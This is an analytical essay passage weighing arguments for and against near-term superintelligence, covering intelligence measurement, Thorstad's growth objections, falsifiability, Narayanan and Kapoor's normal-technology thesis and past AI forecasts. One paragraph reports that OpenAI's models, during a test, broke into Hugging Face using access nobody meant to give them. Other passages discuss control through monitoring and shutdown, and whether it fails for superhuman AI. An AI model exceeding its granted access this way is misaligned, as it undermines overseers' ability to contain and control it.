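Alexander soon replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical. He also thinks there is good evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, or *g*, which Pinker himself has defended. Alexander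 cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and one that found them in AI.

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto gathered the scores of about 100 public language models on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics or programming. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models from one another. This sum accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, or total spread, in the scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent for batteries of tests given to people. If eight tests were all equally correlated, 80 per cent would mean a correlation of about 0.77 between any two of them.

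Alexander is slightly wrong to describe the result as 80 per cent of the variance on "any benchmark". The figure is for the whole set of benchmarks, and two more components, related to reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent. A particular benchmark may follow the general pattern less closely. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems have only a collection of unrelated skills.

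It is much less clear that a factor found in existing models tells us about future ones. Suppose a researcher measured height, vocabulary and running speed in children aged 4 to 14. Older children would do better on all three, so a single factor would explain most of the variance. It would correctly predict that a typical nine-year-old will be taller, faster and more articulate at twelve. It would not help predict the same child's measurements at forty, because people stop growing in their teens and later slow down, while their vocabulary keeps expanding. The three measures rose together only because age increased all of them over the range the researcher sampled.

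Language models' scores have a common cause too. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the general score rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. If a sample includes very small and very large models, their scores will be correlated because bigger models are better at nearly everything. The result supports Alexander's prediction that the next model will be better at most things, as long as companies keep building models in much the same way. It does not show where each ability will level off, or that they will all level off at the same point. It also leaves out abilities that nobody has a benchmark for, such as learning a job over several years.

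Alexander replies to the objection that AI is uneven by arguing that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually pass people even at the things it is relatively bad at. This is true if every ability keeps improving, but the general factor does not guarantee that they all will.

In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of the argument that no machine can be more intelligent than people because intelligence is not a single quantity. They make the same mock argument about size. Some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, so size is not a single quantity, and it makes no sense to call a machine larger than a human. But a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is larger however much each measure counts. Likewise, a machine that beat people in every domain would be more intelligent than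 they are however much each domain counted.

The parody refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It doesn't refute his prediction that no single system will exceed people in everything, because that is a claim about what engineers can build. Shipbuilders had already built cruise ships, whereas nobody had built such a system. Kelly's trade-off is real among designs with the same resources, but a design with far more resources can be better in every respect, as a modern phone outperforms a 1985 desktop computer at any calculation. So the trade-off suggests that a superintelligent machine would be expensive, but doesn't show that building one is impossible.

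The parody also doesn't supply the scale that *Notes from the Circus* asked for. Physicists had used thermometers for more than two centuries before Lord Kelvin proposed an absolute scale of temperature in 1848. Until then, they knew boiling water was hotter than blood but had no basis for calling it twice as hot. Measurements of AI are at roughly that stage. Alexander can rank GPT-6 above GPT-3, but a prediction that a machine will be "a thousand times smarter" than a person has no definite meaning.

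Pinker answered at length on 23 November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Its narrator awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir, and asks of the machine that Alexander fears, "Smarter at what?" By Bostrom's definition, it would be smarter in virtually every domain of interest.

In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, the political writer Hanania suggested to Pinker that years of defending the concept of *g* against bad objections had led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence running across species and machines. This explanation is plausible. But *g* describes how people differ from one another, so it doesn't measure the difference between a person and a squirrel, let alone between a person and a computer.

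### Whether growth could be fast enough

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which would hold even if intelligence were easy to measure. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons for thinking that this idea assumes a scientifically implausible kind of growth.

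Thorstad first argues that people who predict accelerating growth need unusually good evidence, because few things grow at an accelerating rate for long. One reply is that growth has accelerated before. Hanson, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would take off, estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, about every 1,000 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. But the early figures depend on guesses about prehistoric populations, and two accelerations are very few to generalise from. They make a third less outlandish but give no reason to expect AI to cause one, so Thorstad is right that those who predict it must produce the evidence.

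He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014 keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky had an answer to this kind of argument as early as 1996. He said that the researchers' brains were not getting any faster, and that if the researchers were programs running on the chips they designed, each doubling in speed would also double the speed of research.

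An 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If the researchers also worked twice as fast after each doubling, one that took 24 months would be followed by one that took about 14, and then one that took about 8. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as each improvement speeds up research enough. The quantity *r* that Chan and colleagues discuss measures whether this happens in AI software.

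The calculation leaves out the factories, which don't run faster when the designers think faster. Thorstad's third reason is that bottlenecks like this limit the whole process. If AI made nine-tenths of research instantaneous and had no effect on the remaining tenth, research would go ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI became. Kelly calls the failure to see this "thinkism". He argues that no amount of thought about the existing medical literature will reveal how to cure cancer, because the necessary data don't exist until someone does the experiments. Pinker makes the same point in his remark about observation and experiment.

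Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put a number on it. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, models science as a search through hypotheses, of which a fraction *q* are productive. A researcher of ability *β* picks the best hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks one at random. The chance of testing a productive hypothesis is then

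*β* + (1 − *β*)*q*

and each test takes the same time whoever chose it. Let *q* be 0.1, and give an ordinary researcher a *β* of 0.1 and a superintelligence a *β* of 0.9. The ordinary researcher picks a productive hypothesis 19 per cent of the time and the superintelligence 91 per cent, so the superintelligence makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage is greater when productive hypotheses are rarer, but it can never exceed 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is nine. Slow tests hold back even a perfect chooser. In Luuk's simulations it took 902 units of time to make every discovery in a physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital field where tests were 100 times quicker.

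The ninefold limit is less impressive than it looks, because it follows directly from the value of *β* assigned to the ordinary researcher. With the least able researcher Luuk simulated, the limit is 1,000-fold. Intelligence in this model also affects only the choice of which hypothesis to test next. A real superintelligence might design more informative experiments, run thousands at once or replace some with simulations. But Luuk's argument makes it hard to believe that a takeoff that depends on new biology or materials could be what Bostrom called fast, lasting "minutes, hours, or days". The argument is weaker for AI research, most of which takes place on computers, and Luuk accepts that the bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital fields.

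Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and data centres need electricity. Kelly says that no physical quantity is infinite, and asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. The contributor to Persuasion says that virtually every process reaches a steady state and can't improve further.

All this is true of growth in general, but its importance depends on how far away the limits are. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but light is more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient before reaching their limits. That limit would rule out endless growth in hardware, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement over today's systems and doesn't restrict how much better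 software could get.

Finally, Thorstad argues that more hardware adds surprisingly little intelligence. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that computing power grew exponentially in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, while performance rose roughly linearly. Two leading proponents have said much the same. Altman describes intelligence as roughly the logarithm of resources, so each equal step in intelligence takes several times the resources of the last. Kurzweil told Kelly that AI needs exponential improvements in computing and algorithms to rise one level at a time.

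The straight line is partly a matter of units. Chess ratings use Elo points, and a player with a lead of 400 points can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But a change of units can't settle whether self-improvement will speed up, which depends on how intelligence feeds back into resources. Suppose Altman is right, and intelligence *I* equals *a* ln *C*, where *C* stands for resources and *a* is a constant. If more intelligent machines increase the percentage rate at which resources grow, then

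d*C*/d*t* = *kIC*, which gives d*I*/d*t* = *akI*

and intelligence grows exponentially in spite of the poor returns. If they only add resources in proportion to their intelligence, then

d*C*/d*t* = *kI*, which gives d*I*/d*t* = *akI*/*C*

and growth dies away as *C* gets larger. Better software is closer to the first case, because it makes every existing chip more useful, at least until further improvements become too hard to find. Building power stations is closer to the second. Thorstad's evidence therefore counts heavily against an explosion driven by hardware and much less against one driven by software.

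*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) gives more recent figures that seem to show diminishing returns. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the leading models were already close to 90 by 2024, so the gains would have shrunk even if AI had been improving faster than ever.

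Thorstad's argument is strong against the view that building a clever enough machine would naturally lead to an intelligence explosion. It is less relevant to whether superintelligence is near. A machine could greatly exceed people in virtually every domain without being orders of magnitude more intelligent, and ordinary progress might produce one without an explosion.

### What would prove the claims wrong

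In his letter to Alexander, Pinker remarked that people should bet on verifiable predictions. The philosopher Karl Popper used a similar idea to define science in 1934. He held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. Einstein's theory predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have refuted it by measuring a different angle during the eclipse of 1919. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could explain equally well why one man drowned a child and another died trying to save one.

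By Popper's test, the claim that superintelligence is possible is not scientific, because however long people wait without seeing one, it might still come later. Popper said the same of any claim that something exists at some unspecified place and time. The opposite claim, that superintelligence is impossible, is scientific, because a single example would refute it. Whether a claim can be refuted doesn't show whether it is true.

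Other claims fall in between. Luuk quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that after a critical point, self-improvement will reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that we might have superintelligent AI researchers within a year, then added, "We also might not."

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | No observation. Only a proof that the laws of nature forbid it |
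| An ultraintelligent machine would cause an intelligence explosion (Good) | Such a machine designing its successors for years with no explosion |
| After a critical point, superintelligence takes weeks or less (Yudkowsky) | A system that passes the point and is not superintelligent months later |
| Superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year (Zvi) | Nothing |
| GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6 (Alexander) | GPT-9 doing worse on most of a set of tests chosen beforehand |
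| By the end of 2027, AI will do all the coding at a leading AI company | Every such company still needing human programmers in January 2028 |

The claims by Good and Yudkowsky are refutable in principle, but nobody can test either until a certain kind of machine exists. Testing Yudkowsky's claim also requires a way to recognise the critical point without relying on the explosion that he says follows it. Otherwise, he could say that any system that failed to explode had not reached that point.

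El Louadi proves less than he thinks when he writes that the record to November 2025 contains "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. The record refutes Good's guess of 1978, but it is much weaker evidence against Good's argument, which concerns what will happen once a machine surpasses people at designing machines. El Louadi also contrasts speculation about superintelligence with present harms, which he says meet the ordinary standard of falsifiability. But one of his examples, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is also a forecast, since most of those people still have their jobs.

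Forecasts with dates are the easiest to check, but they are usually probabilities, which a single event rarely refutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with Kokotajlo and others in April 2025, describes a superintelligence that kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that 2027 was the year its writers considered most likely at the time, while their median dates were "somewhat longer". Even the most likely year may have a low probability. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027 and another gives it 1 per cent. If it happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 20 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 99 to 80. One year without the event is therefore only weak evidence against the first forecaster, though several such years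 in a row would be stronger evidence.

Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which Pinker reports as between one in five and one in three, are harder to assess. Nobody would be left to check them if it happened, and humanity's survival wouldn't refute them, because he considers survival more likely. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points", which is a fair criticism if someone offers only a number. *AI 2027* also includes earlier steps, such as the automation of programming, that people can check years before the supposed catastrophe.

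Scientists don't always give up a theory when a prediction fails, and they are often right not to. When astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of where he had told them to look. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist.

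The philosopher Imre Lakatos used cases like these to argue that we should judge a whole research programme over time. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters protect by adjusting their other assumptions. He called a programme progressive if these adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explained away failures.

Scaling has been a progressive programme. OpenAI's researchers predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used no more than a thousandth of its computing power. The intelligence explosion has a worse record, since its supporters have kept the central idea and moved the date. But a newer version could still prove progressive. If *r* is above 1, software should double in quality at ever shorter intervals once AI does all the research, even with a fixed supply of chips. Researchers could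 measure those intervals, and if they lengthened, that would count against this version.

### The sceptics' predictions

Sceptics who say that language models can't lead to superintelligence should meet the same standard. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, joined the argument in September 2026, after several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that "simply scaling LLMs" (large language models) "won't be nearly enough". He thinks such machines are many key innovations away, if they are possible at all. He dismisses the hope that models will make those innovations themselves as a trope from the 1960s.

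He is right that no one has published a design for a superintelligent machine. But companies have often trained a model first and found out afterwards what it could do, so the lack of a design is weaker evidence than it would be for a bridge. The age of the idea that machines will improve themselves isn't evidence against it either. But the companies should explain how self-improvement would work in practice, which he complains they leave out.

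Newport's prediction about scaling is hard to refute because companies never only scale their models. Since 2024 they have also trained models to reason at length before answering, given them tools and set them to work in groups. Even if a language model built this way became superintelligent, Newport could reply that his prediction still held, because these changes were some of the innovations he had in mind. To make the claim testable, he would have to say now which changes count as scaling, and name something that language models will still be unable to do in, say, 2029 without a further breakthrough.

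Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has given a mechanism, so his version is easier to test. A language model writes one token at a time. In talks in 2023 LeCun argued that if each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* tokens will be right with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is one in a thousand, LeCun's formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 37 per cent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer a chance of about one in 22,000. Long pieces of faultless work should then be almost impossible. Yet Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The formula fails here because the model can try another step when Lean rejects one. It may be a better guide in fields where nothing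 catches the mistakes.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table will move if you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Later models answered such questions easily, which refuted the example but not the general argument, because describing a push is much easier than controlling a robot's arm. A better standard is his observation that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He would be wrong if a system with a language model at its core could learn unfamiliar physical skills that quickly. If companies managed it only by replacing the language model with something that learns from video how the world responds to actions, as he favours, he would be right about language models, but superintelligence could still arrive just as soon.

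## The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that AI may keep improving quickly but argues that its effects on the economy and society will still take decades, as those of electricity did. Newport and LeCun expect language models to reach a limit, but this case against imminent superintelligence doesn't depend on one.

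A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics and expect a change perhaps as large as the one electricity brought. In a guide to their views, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Their forecast of slow change never depended on AI progress stalling, so the quality of a new model is not evidence for or against it.

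### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models. Factory electrification went through the same stages.

| Stage | Language models | Electricity in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A model that can write code | The dynamo and the electric motor |
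| Product development | A code editor with the model built in | Power stations, and motors that a factory can buy |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | One large motor in place of the steam engine |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Factories rebuilt around many small motors |

The last step in adopting electric power, redesigning the factory, was the slowest. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, use lighter buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory and new ways of working, and an owner whose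 old factory still ran well had no reason to hurry.

David (1990), an economic historian, measured the delay for electricity. In 1899, nearly twenty years after the first power stations, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth sped up in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors. He wrote that an observer in 1900 could have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Steam took even longer. An IMF article (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its gains came only after 1830, about half a century after James Watt's engine went on sale.

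AI has its own obstacles at each stage. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless for warning the doctor. Laws and institutions can delay adoption much longer. American air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

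Electricity is a fair precedent, but not the only one. The economist Paul Krugman gives equal weight to the long boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies didn't drive, and to the productivity gains from information technology, which ended disappointingly early. These cases suggest that the lag between an invention and its payoff has no standard length. AI also differs from electricity in that a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, whereas someone had to run a wire to every factory.

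Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. This example partly undercuts their argument, because the use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the kind of model automatically. Better product design quickly changed a habit that had seemed slow to change. A product update can't change a hospital's liability rules, so the argument is stronger for the last stage than for the third.

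### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and in their later guide they say it is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that human ability has never depended on biology alone, which is a different objection from Kelly's that there is no single ladder of intelligence. People today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because they have writing, mathematics and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think comparing an AI system with an unaided person leaves out most of what makes people capable, including AI itself.

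This is a good reason to compare machines with people who have good tools. Superintelligence is still a coherent idea, because a machine could outperform a person using those tools. In chess, teams of people and computers used to beat computers playing alone, but the programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but think few real-world tasks resemble it, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

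Narayanan and Kapoor argue that relying on "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence has clouded thinking about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A crude program that controls a power station has far more power in this sense than a brilliant system that can only answer questions. They therefore want to control what AI systems are allowed to do, by limiting their access, monitoring them and building in ways to shut them off. They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control.

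The distinction between capability and power is sound, and people who assume that a more intelligent AI would be in charge ignore it. But capability can also be a way of getting power. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they used access that nobody had meant to give them. This happened during a test, which is a problem for the guide's claim that benefits and risks arise when AI is "deployed, not when it is developed". Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that a better-isolated network would have stopped the attack. They would then have to accept that a laboratory's own experiments can be a source of danger.

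### Alexander's reply

In 2025, Alexander and his colleagues responded at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project. They dispute six of the essay's theses, but say their biggest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. They expect AI to enter a self-improving loop within 2 to 10 years, and to come out of it capable enough that all the essay's judgements about what AI can't do will be irrelevant.

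Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned such a loop of self-improvement. They later explained that they don't think it would lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. A better model still needs data from the world, customers who trust it and permission to act. Alexander's side can accept all this and still ask how long those obstacles would hold against a system much more capable than the people who maintain them. No such system exists, so neither side can support its view with an example.

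A more concrete disagreement is over Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded them for forecasting as well as possible, so it would be surprising if they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant teams of skilled forecasters with data and simple software. In their view, such teams already get almost everything out of the available information, and the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, which more thinking can't remove.

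The limit on forecasting accuracy depends on how predictable elections are, so evolution doesn't settle whether AI can forecast them better than people. It would help to have AI systems and trained teams forecast the same few hundred events from the same information. If the AI systems were clearly more accurate, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about forecasting. Persuasion is harder to test fairly, because an AI system that talks people into giving to charity hasn't necessarily got them to act against their interests.

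*AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes a simpler objection. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. That is logically correct. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They say they only recommend treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, a claim they call "very weak" and, to many readers, "almost tautological". But a claim that weak can't show that superintelligence isn't coming. Only their specific predictions, which are not tautological, could show that.

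### What both sides accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. The article lists eleven points of agreement. The most important points are about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. This definition is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

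Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one task, people will move to another, and the tasks AI can't yet do will slow the whole process. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether it will come that soon. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create it just by training larger models in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from long experience in the world, at the speed of real events, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

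More surprisingly, all five agreed about the near future. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also expected AI to be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. That prediction depends heavily on what "independently" means, and they didn't say how much human guidance would disqualify a discovery.

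Like the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both sides agree that no present AI system should control critical infrastructure and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect one. The *AI 2027* team expects control methods such as monitoring to fail once AI becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor think control is achievable without a scientific breakthrough.

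### The argument in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied their account to programming, the job in which AI has advanced fastest and regulation gets in the way least. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they describe much office work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but someone still has to find out what a customer needs, choose between conflicting demands and take responsibility when the software fails. They argue that greater capability alone won't remove the outer layers.

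They use layoffs as evidence. In March 2025, New York began asking employers who file notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause, according to the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) summary of the essay. They conclude that the data still don't show AI causing mass unemployment. This counts against predictions of sudden mass layoffs at today's level of ability. It is weaker evidence about slower changes, since a company that stops hiring beginners files no notice. Employers may also not want to tick the box.

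They have also worked on the gap between what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can do and what people can rely on them to do. Their paper with Stephan Rabanser, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises, suggests measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose two agents are equally accurate, each completing 90 per cent of bookings, but one always fails on the same kind of website and the other fails unpredictably. A travel company could use the first by sending the difficult sites to a person, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

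In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity. His newsletter's introduction to the talk names recursive self-improvement as one possible discontinuity, and he told the audience why he wasn't worried about it. The 2025 guide had already made this exception, saying in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. The exception matters because if the framework holds only until AI begins to improve itself rapidly, its success before then isn't evidence that AI won't do so.

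### Adoption and revenue

Adoption data mostly fit the account so far. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. If that pace continued, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5 per cent of factory power to half. But this comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it would on a like-for-like measure, because David measured the share of power that motors supplied, whereas the survey also counts firms that use AI only a little.

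In a 2024 survey cited in Narayanan's slides, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Even if it had doubled what they produced in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5 per cent. The share of hours is probably higher now, because the survey predates most of today's agents.

Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if firms had adopted AI without reorganising their work around it. The 37 per cent figure relies on what managers report and doesn't measure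 the size of the effect.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang looked at programming itself. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A rough calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose both figures apply to the same programmers, coding now goes 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else has changed. If coding was originally a fraction *f* of the work behind each release, then

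1/(1 − *f* + *f*/2.8) = 1.3

which makes *f* about 0.36. Instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent, because the other 64 per cent of the work would remain. This is the sandwich in numbers. The gap could also mean that much of the extra code was unnecessary, or that firms wrote programs for their own use, which nobody would release or download.

If AI companies' reported revenue is even roughly right, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardly anyone has found a use for AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and, according to its finance chief, more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. None of these figures is audited,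 and the most recent are the least certain.

The two companies' reported sales are easier to reconcile with slow diffusion. Together they come to about $135 billion a year, a little over 0.1 per cent of world output. Crafts explained steam's delayed effects in the same way, since steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to speed up its growth much. Revenue also measures what customers spend, not what they gain. But if those sales tripled every year for three more years, they would reach about 3 per cent of world output, and it would be hard to keep describing the spread of AI as slow.

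### What would separate the two accounts

Both sides expect many of the results that people argue about, so these results can't show which side is right. Examples include higher benchmark scores and an agent's failure to book a flight.

Some other results could count against the view that AI is a normal technology. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would change his mind if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test is demanding because the assistant would have to be reliable at tasks nobody had prepared it for, though someone has to decide how many mistakes it could make and still count as working. Another test is whether the delays get shorter. If releases and profits began to rise as fast as coding activity, AI would be getting through the outer layers of the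 sandwich, which would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability can't do this.

The most direct test would come if a company automated all of its AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress would then speed up dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to remain limited by the need for experience outside the laboratory. If the company's models then became much better at unfamiliar jobs without new data from users, that would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor. If the models improved only at tasks a computer can check, and became good at other work only after years of doing it, that would count against the proponents.

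Adoption elsewhere in the economy is no substitute for that test, because AI companies don't face the usual barriers to using their own models. The people who train a model can start using it the same day, without a sales contract or a regulator's approval, and can reorganise their work around it whenever they like. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Spending doesn't measure progress, but the increase shows how quickly adoption can happen without those barriers.

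Nuclear physics developed in a similar way. The United States built and used atomic bombs in 1945, more than ten years before its first full-scale commercial nuclear power station began supplying electricity. Factories' use of nuclear energy in 1944 would not have shown how much progress physicists had made.

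## How the forecasts are made and how they have fared

No company has yet automated all of its AI research, so estimates of when superintelligence might arrive still rest on forecasts. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and some can now be checked because the dates they predicted have passed.

### Predictions that AI would arrive

In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The same year Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Both were wrong. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

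Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that one would. The bet's rules require two-hour interviews, so the five-minute typed chats in which language models have fooled people don't settle it.

In 1999, Kurzweil also made many predictions about life in 2009. He later judged 86 per cent of his predictions for that year correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, asked volunteers to check his predictions for 2009, and only 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". The two lists of predictions weren't identical, but much of the gap probably comes from how generously each side read vague wording. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala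 and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

Recent predictions could be checked sooner. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. That did not happen by Bostrom's standard. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. He has since claimed only that it writes most of the code at major AI companies, so his prediction was too early but right about the direction.

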